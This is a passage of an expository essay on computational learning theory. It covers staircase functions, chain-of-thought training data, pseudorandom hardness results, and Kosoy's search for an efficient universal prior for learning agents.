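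Adding even one intermediate term to the target can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn it. With 100 inputs, a target consisting only of the product of eight bits should take about 10¹⁴ steps. If the target also contains the product of the first four of these bits, the number falls to about 10⁶.

The conjecture matches the lower bounds for correlational queries. A version of it has been proved for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using a network with one hidden layer whose layers are trained one after the other. For a target that depends on one direction, the leap equals the information exponent. The target z³ − 3z therefore has leap 3, yet gradient descent can learn it from roughly d examples if it reuses them. So the leap describes training on fresh examples with the squared error, and other ways of training can do better.

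Targets with a small leap are easy to learn, but the hard constructions have a large one. The leap of a single parity is the number of bits it uses. A pseudorandom function on uniformly random bits can't have a noticeable correlation with any product of a few inputs, because an observer could check all such products and use the correlation to tell the function from a random one. Gradient descent therefore has no low-degree term to learn first and build on.

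It is much less clear whether images or text contain staircases. Pixels are not independent, so the definition does not apply to them directly, and the experiments used synthetic inputs.

### Training data that includes intermediate steps

In a staircase, the intermediate parts are contained in the label, but training data can also provide them separately. Suppose each example of a 100-bit parity comes with a running total, the parity of the relevant bits read so far. Whenever an input bit is 1, the total changes if that bit is relevant and stays the same if it isn't. Each example therefore shows whether the bit is relevant at about half of the positions, and 14 examples are enough to cover every position with a probability of more than 99%. Similarly, in the experiment with pictures of sloping lines, training was much faster when the network also received the slope of each picture.

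In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of chain-of-thought data. A chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. In the theory, a rule reads a string and produces one more symbol. Applying the rule T times produces a chain of T symbols, the last of which is the answer. The learner sees either whole chains or only the answers, and in both cases must predict the answers to new questions.

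A whole chain contains T ordinary labelled examples of the rule, because each symbol is the rule's output on the string before it. If the rule is a single threshold unit, linear programming can find a unit that fits all these examples, so learning takes polynomial time. A learner that sees only the final answers has to find a unit that gives the right result after being applied T times. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn from final answers alone in general, even if it may output any predictor that runs fast instead of a threshold unit. The obstacle is computation, since on the order of d² examples with only final answers contain enough information to learn a unit with d weights.

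Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) showed in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that one threshold unit, applied repeatedly after a fixed preprocessing of the input, can reproduce any circuit of s threshold gates on n inputs. This takes on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps, or roughly a million of each for 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, ignoring constants. In the earlier construction by Joshi and colleagues, the resources required grew exponentially with the number of layers in the circuit.

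A pseudorandom function has a circuit of polynomial size, so a single unit, applied repeatedly, can compute it. Learning such units from final answers alone is therefore hard if one-way functions exist, which is a weaker assumption than earlier proofs needed. But the same units are easy to learn when the training examples include the whole chain of intermediate steps. The cryptographic proofs work only because the learner doesn't see those steps. An attacker can produce any number of ciphertexts with the right answers, but can't produce the decryption steps without the private key.

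### Chains from different sources

Correct intermediate steps do not always help a learner. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of intermediate steps from two sources that always reach the same answers by different steps. Each source uses a single threshold unit, so either one alone would be easy to learn from. In one setting, each source supplies the chains for part of the inputs, and the learner knows which source wrote each training chain. If lattice problems are hard enough or local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm can in general learn to predict the answers there even slightly better than chance.

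The learner can fit one predictor to each source, but each predictor is reliable only on the kind of question that its source answered in the training data. If the rule that divides the questions between the sources is hard to learn, the learner can't reliably choose between the predictors on a new question. It could still output both answers, one of which would probably be right.

In a second setting, the learner receives a mixture of chains without knowing which source wrote which. A small set of chains from a single source is enough for efficient learning, but a much larger unsorted mixture can still be hard to learn from. If the learner can choose which questions to send to each source as it goes along, it can learn efficiently to any accuracy, and the number of chains it needs from each source doesn't depend on that accuracy.

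These results fit the way developers prepare training data. Joshi and colleagues describe NuminaMath-CoT, a data set of solutions collected from school exercises, olympiads and online forums and rewritten in a uniform format. But this practice is only indirect evidence, because developers could prefer uniform data for other reasons.

The theory also assumes that each step is easy to learn. This is provably true for a threshold unit, but for transformers, which are hard to learn in the worst case, it is only commonly believed to hold for uniform chains. Chains of thought therefore break the question of why gradient descent succeeds into smaller questions about each step. They also don't explain its success on image classifiers, which usually train on photographs and labels without intermediate steps.

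In their one experiment on photographs, Magen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the image collection CIFAR-10, recorded the outputs of its units, and used these records as chains to train a single repeated ReLU. The repeated unit gave the same answer as the original network on about 99% of test images. This shows that intermediate steps can transfer a solution that training has already found, but it doesn't explain how the original network found that solution from labels alone.

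### Training as a search for programs

A more ambitious view is that deep learning is a form of program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits the data. On this view, training favours short programs built from reusable parts, and so approximates Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that uses every program and gives shorter ones more weight. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly, but gradient descent is fast enough to use.

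The best evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples and later switched to a general method, which represents each number as an angle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. Olah and colleagues had found simpler structures in a network trained on photographs. Its car detector, for example, combines the outputs of detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies.

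Critics object that every program computes a function, so saying that networks learn programs adds little to saying that they fit functions. Defenders reply that the claim is about mechanism. A table of memorised sums and the trigonometric method give the same answers on the training data, but only the second also works on new pairs. This reply requires a way to tell which program a set of weights implements, and nobody has a general definition of what it means for weights to implement a program. Because weights change continuously and programs are discrete, it is unclear which changes in the weights produce a different program. Researchers have also fully decoded only small or unusually tidy networks.

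A preference for short programs can't explain why training is fast, although it might explain why a network that fits its data also predicts new cases well. A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key has a very short program, consisting of some fixed code and the key. A learner with unlimited time that preferred short programs would find it from a few thousand examples. But the hardness theorems imply that gradient descent can't find it in polynomial time, and neither can any other method.

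Defenders of the view accept that gradient descent falls well short of Solomonoff induction here. Some suggest that it reaches complicated programs through simpler ones, each of which lowers the error. That would avoid the objection, because a pseudorandom function has no simpler versions that help predict it. But this is essentially the staircase idea, and it depends on the same unproven assumption about real tasks.

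### Evidence from real data

The explanations that pass the test are the least supported by real data. In the table, "hard targets" means the parities and cryptographic functions that efficient or statistical-query learners fail to learn.

| Property | Do hard targets have it? | Evidence from real data |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant images | They can, if the labels are pseudorandom | Measured in natural images |
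| Compositional sparsity | Yes | Follows for any task that a fast program can do |
| Short program | Yes, for pseudorandom functions | Indirect: readable circuits in some trained networks |
| Local correlation | No | A small test on patches of ImageNet photographs (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz) |
| Small leap | No | None; experiments used synthetic inputs |
| Visible intermediate steps | No; the learner sees only final answers | Worked solutions in training text; one CIFAR-10 experiment with another network's records (Magen and colleagues) |

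Local correlation is probably the easiest of the last three to test at scale, since one can measure how well small patches of an image predict its label. But a high correlation would explain only the start of training. Measuring a leap is harder because one must first know which features correspond to the input bits.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect more progress from theories that accurately predict how training typically behaves than from worst-case guarantees. They point to simplified networks that researchers can already analyse completely. They acknowledge that no unified theory yet explains why neural networks learn so well, and that the distributions of real data "have defied simple characterization".

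## What do the hardness results demand of an efficient prior for a learning agent?

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses, and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict well. Solomonoff induction, which uses every computer program as a hypothesis, is uncomputable, so a learner with limited time needs a different prior. If one-way functions exist, that prior can't simply cover every efficient program.

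### The frugal universal prior

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, with the aim of making AI systems provably safe. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which predicts with Solomonoff's prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. AIXI is uncomputable, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) asks for a "frugal universal prior" with four properties:

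- It gives higher probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
- For each hypothesis, it is feasible to find a nearly optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions), for example in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
- If the environment contains no traps, meaning irreversible mistakes, some feasible learning algorithm has a good regret bound.

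Regret is the reward an agent misses because it didn't know the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy thinks the requirement about regret is probably strictly stronger than the one about policies.

Efficient learning is already possible for some priors over Markov decision processes, which describe an environment as a set of states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. But the number of states has to be small, and a world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has 10¹⁰⁰ joint states. These priors also usually have no preference for simple hypotheses, and they exclude traps. With traps, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard when the prior covers only a handful of deterministic hypotheses.

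The requirement about policies rules out some hypotheses that are easy to simulate. Suppose an environment multiplies two large random primes, shows the agent the product, and gives a reward for finding the factors. A short, fast program can run this environment, but an agent that knows the program still has to factor the number.

### A 128-bit key

These requirements conflict even when the learner only has to predict. For example, a prior might give each efficient program of length L a weight of 2^(−L), and the learner might have to predict the labels yᵢ = f_s(xᵢ) of a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key s. We can measure its success by log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the learner gave probability p to the label that occurred. A coin-toss guess loses 1 bit, and a correct prediction made with 99% confidence loses about 0.014 bits.

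The Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of all the programs, weighted by the prior and by how well each has predicted so far. The probability it gives to a whole sequence of labels is

M(y₁, …, yₘ) = Σ 2^(−|p|) · p(y₁, …, yₘ),

where the sum runs over all programs p in the prior. One of these programs consists of some fixed code, c bits long, and the correct key. It gives the true labels probability 1, so M is at least 2^(−(128+c)). The losses on the individual labels add up to log₂(1/M), so

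total loss ≤ 128 + c bits,

however many labels there are. If the fixed code takes 2,000 bits, the mixture loses at most 2,128 bits on 10,000 labels, and at most 2,128 bits on a million.

An efficient predictor loses about one bit on every label, as it would on real coin tosses, because if it lost noticeably less, we could use it to distinguish f_s from a random function. After 10,000 labels, its total loss is therefore about 10,000 bits.

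*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for pseudorandom generators. When a generator stretches a short seed to n bits, the best efficient model of the output has an expected loss of more than n − 2 − nε bits, where ε is the largest advantage any efficient observer has in distinguishing the output from random bits.

So no efficient algorithm comes close to this mixture on every hypothesis in it. If each correct guess earns 1, an efficient agent would collect about 5,000 in 10,000 rounds, while one that knew the key would collect 10,000. The regret grows in proportion to time. This example still meets the requirement about policies, because anyone who knows the key can compute the best guess quickly.

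A regret bound has to hold for each hypothesis separately, so it must cover every member of this family even though the family has little effect on average performance. That effect is small because the members together have a prior weight of only about 2^(−c), although this weight does not shrink as the keys get longer.

Limiting the running time of the hypotheses doesn't help, because pseudorandom functions are fast to compute. Making slow programs less likely, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does, doesn't help either. If a prior divides each program's weight by the number of steps the program takes per label, and f_s takes a million steps, the bound on the mixture's loss rises by only 20 bits. Kosoy notes that such restrictions typically make an agent computable but still intractable.

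### A limit that needs no assumption

Even without cryptography, a predictor can't handle every program that runs about as fast as it does. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) generalises an argument of this kind by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of bits by always choosing the bit that the predictor considers less likely, so its loss is at least one bit at every step. A program can compute this sequence by simulating the predictor and doing the opposite.

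The same construction works with time limits. If the predictor takes n³ steps to predict the nth bit, a program can generate the first n bits of the contrary sequence in roughly n⁴ steps. A learner therefore has to be slower than some of the hypotheses it is meant to learn. Making it somewhat slower is not always enough, because pseudorandom functions can be computed within a fixed polynomial time bound but cannot be learned in any polynomial amount of time.

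### If one-way functions did not exist

The argument about keys assumes only that one-way functions exist, since these are enough to build pseudorandom functions. This assumption is weaker than the hardness of lattice problems or the existence of local generators. Even if someone broke all the lattice problems behind the network theorems, a prior over all efficient programs would still be intractable as long as some other one-way function remained secure.

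Without one-way functions, efficient prediction would be possible in a broad sense. Suppose a fixed, efficient random process chooses an environment, which then efficiently generates a sequence. A polynomial-time algorithm could then extrapolate most sequences produced this way, including the labels of a function whose key was drawn at random. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) traces this result to a 1990 paper by Impagliazzo and Levin, who suggested without proof that universal prediction is feasible exactly when one-way functions don't exist. Hirahara and Nanashima proved it in 2023.

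The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x) measures the simplicity of a string x by the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Liu and Pass showed in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is hard to compute on average for uniformly random strings.

A generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 10,000 bits illustrates the connection. If its code takes 2,000 bits, every output has a complexity of at most 2,128 bits. But fewer than one in 2^7,000 of all 10,000-bit strings have a program shorter than 3,000 bits, so anyone who could compute Kᵗ could tell the generator's output from random strings. The full proof takes more work, because an algorithm that is right on most strings could still be wrong on the generator's rare outputs. In the other direction, running a program is easy, and finding a short program for a given output means reversing that computation.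 If every efficient computation were easy to reverse on typical inputs, Kᵗ would be easy to compute on average.

The average-case result leaves out some environments. In 2025, Hirahara and Nanashima included them by making a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can approximate Kᵗ for every string. Under this assumption, a single polynomial-time algorithm predicts accurately in most rounds for any environment that an s-bit program generates efficiently, once the number of rounds is large enough compared with s. The assumption would follow from P = NP and may be weaker than P = NP, but it is false if one-way functions exist.

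Hardly anyone expects one-way functions not to exist, so a practical prior has to give something up.

### A narrower language for hypotheses

The most direct way to avoid the hardness results is to describe hypotheses in a language that can't express pseudorandom functions. This is a severe restriction, because a language whose short descriptions can combine NAND gates freely can describe any small circuit, including one that computes f_s. The cryptographic theorems also rule out much weaker languages if learning has to succeed from random examples on any input distribution. Under their various assumptions, finite automata, DNF formulas and networks with one hidden layer are all too expressive.

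A prior can avoid some of these results because it covers the inputs as well as the labels. For instance, it could include networks with positive output weights only when the inputs are Gaussian, a case for which efficient algorithms exist. But an agent that encountered such a network on other inputs would have no guarantee.

Kosoy prefers to look for a compositional language, one that builds large models from small parts. The most developed candidate in the 2023 agenda is compositional polytope-MDPs. Its two operations combine parts that don't interact and arrange processes on different time scales in a hierarchy. An agent can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, even though the number of joint states may be exponential. Regret bounds for learning such environments were still a goal for further research. The obvious weakness is that most real-world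 objects do interact.

Another candidate, string machines, constructs automata from diagrams. The full version can build any Turing machine, so it would have to be restricted, and the agenda leaves open how expressive the restricted version would be.

A narrow language also makes the choice of language more important. The lengths of a string's shortest programs in two universal programming languages differ by at most a constant, because each language can simulate the other. Two restricted languages may be unable to simulate each other, so a hypothesis that is short in one may have no description in the other. Sterkenburg questions whether even Solomonoff's theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor or an ideal for machine learning. A restricted prior needs a further argument that its measure of simplicity fits the world. "Sufficiently rich" is also an informal condition, so nobody can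 prove that a given language meets it.

The real world is bound to contain things that a tractable hypothesis language cannot describe, such as encrypted messages. An agent limited to that language then has no true hypothesis to converge to. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes infra-Bayesianism, which replaces single probability distributions with sets of distributions and judges a policy by its worst case over the set. A hypothesis can then be partial, for example by describing when encrypted messages arrive and how long they are without specifying their contents.

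### Competing only with efficient predictors

One can weaken the guarantee instead of restricting the hypotheses. The Bayesian mixture is an unfair benchmark for an efficient learner because it has unlimited time. Hirahara and Nanashima give a family of polynomial-time algorithms that predict the next bit of a sequence accurately whenever any efficient predictor can, to within a constant error. Their proof relies on no unproved assumptions.

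The algorithm divides the sequence into blocks of a fixed length. To predict the next bit, it generates random programs, gives each one all the earlier blocks as input, and runs each for a limited time. It takes the first program whose output begins with the bits already seen in the current block, and predicts the bit that follows them in that output.

This works because a successful predictor is a program that can read the history. If its code is c bits long, a random program is a copy of it with probability about 2^(−c). This adds about c bits of log loss per block, which is little if the blocks are long. No efficient predictor does much better than guessing on the labels of a pseudorandom function, so the guarantee does not require the prior to do better either.

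The running time is polynomial only because the block length counts as a constant. Suppose the competing predictor has 1,000 bits of code, and we allow at most 0.01 bits of extra loss per bit of data. The blocks then need to be about 100,000 bits long, and finding a program that matches most of a block could take roughly 2^100,000 attempts. Hirahara and Nanashima concede that the algorithm may be too slow to be practical. They contrast it with large language models, which perform well but may not be optimal in this sense.

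For an agent, the guarantee is also limited because it covers prediction but not planning. It doesn't specify which facts the learner will discover or how much data it will need, whereas a regret bound for a known class of hypotheses would specify both.

### Excusing the learner for random keys

A more selective option is to keep all the efficient programs but expect less of the learner when a program contains an arbitrary key. Even agents with unlimited computing power need a similar exception. In an example from Kosoy's agenda, an agent enters a password one bit at a time, receives a reward if it is correct, and otherwise starts again. A 20-bit password has about a million possible values, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average, or ten million steps. An agent that knew the password would need only 20 steps. Because the environment also has a short description, no regret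 bound that grows polynomially with description length can hold here.

A bound could instead allow regret to grow exponentially with the number of arbitrary bits in the hypothesis, while remaining strict about the rest of the program. It would allow about 2¹²⁸ failures on a pseudorandom function, which is effectively no guarantee, but could still require the agent to learn programs without hidden keys.

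The difficulty is to define which bits are arbitrary. Finzi and colleagues offer a possible starting point with a quantity they call epiplexity. For a random source of data, they take the efficient model P that minimises

|P| + expected log loss.

The length of this model is the epiplexity, which measures the structure in the data. The model's expected loss measures what looks random to an efficient observer. For a generator with a random 128-bit seed and 10,000 bits of output, the loss is close to 10,000 bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant. But the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 128 bits plus a constant, so the same data is simple by that measure.

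However, this classification depends on the seed being random. If the seed is fixed and we measure the single string it produces, the best model can contain the seed and predict the string perfectly. The 128 bits then count as structure, although no efficient learner could find them from the data. Epiplexity describes the best efficient model, which can be much harder to find than to run.

Excusing every arbitrary bit would also be too lenient. A telephone number is as arbitrary as a key, but a learner can read it directly from the data. A useful definition would have to excuse only the bits that a learner cannot efficiently recover from the data.

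### Letting the learner ask questions

An agent can run experiments, whereas the learner in most hardness theorems only receives random examples. Experiments can make a hard class easy to learn. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits, and each answer is wrong with probability 1/4, independently each time. With random examples, this is learning parity with noise. A learner that chooses its inputs can set one bit to 1 and the others to 0, so that the correct answer reveals whether that bit is in the parity. If it repeats this query 101 times for each bit and takes the majority answer, it finds the whole parity with more than 99.9% confidence after 10,100 queries.

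Finite automata benefit in a similar way. Kosoy's agenda points to algorithms that learn an automaton by running it on chosen inputs and receiving a counterexample whenever they propose a wrong one. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of states. If the learner only needs to do well on a known distribution, it can look for counterexamples itself by testing its proposal on random inputs. Kosoy wants to use such algorithms in agents that learn about computations by running programs. But an automaton built from 20 two-state parts has about a million states, so Kosoy seeks algorithms whose complexity depends on the length of a compositional description instead.

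Queries don't help a learner with pseudorandom functions, which are defined to look random even to an observer who chooses the inputs. They also don't help with passwords, because each wrong guess rules out only one possibility. In a world with traps, an agent may be unable to undo an experiment.

### Reading the prior off deep learning

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers it plausible that transformers and similar systems already serve as learning algorithms for the frugal universal prior. If so, a rigorous theory of deep learning would reveal what that prior is. Kosoy does not prioritize developing such a theory because many academic researchers already work on it and a breakthrough could make AI systems much more capable.

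*Deep learning as program synthesis* sets out a similar view, that training is a search for programs, but leaves open how gradient descent could search so efficiently.

The hardness results imply that any prior describing what training favours has to include how easily gradient descent can reach a function. The distribution of starting weights doesn't include this. Drawing a network's weights at random gives some probability to every function the network can compute, so a Bayesian learner with this prior and unlimited time would eventually learn f_s, which gradient descent can't do in polynomial time.

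Perhaps no prior exactly describes how gradient descent learns. When gradient descent learns a staircase function, the terms it has already learned determine which ones it can find next. An exact Bayesian learner has no such dependence, since its final beliefs depend only on the prior and the data.

Kosoy's later work has focused on composition. In a post introducing *Ambiguous Online Learning*, her paper on learners that may predict several labels at once, she conjectures that understanding compositionality is a key missing ingredient in deriving efficient algorithms with strong guarantees. She still thinks deep learning probably satisfies such guarantees, although nobody knows how to formulate them. Her attempts to get efficient compositional learners from the paper's framework "haven't produced much so far", and she is more optimistic about other approaches.

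One reader of the post asked why people trying to make superintelligent AI safe need this work. Kosoy replied that without rigorous guarantees about how a learning algorithm generalises, nobody can know that it will infer the intended goal from its training data. Such a prior would be valuable for this reason, but her argument isn't evidence that one exists.

Few people are working on the problem. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, offered new researchers projects that included string machines and compositional control theory, but she cancelled that year's programme for lack of funding. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal to hire a third researcher for her group, also failed to raise money. It lists compositional learning theory among the group's main areas and suggests that the work could explain what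 deep learning favours or produce a competing algorithm with provable guarantees.
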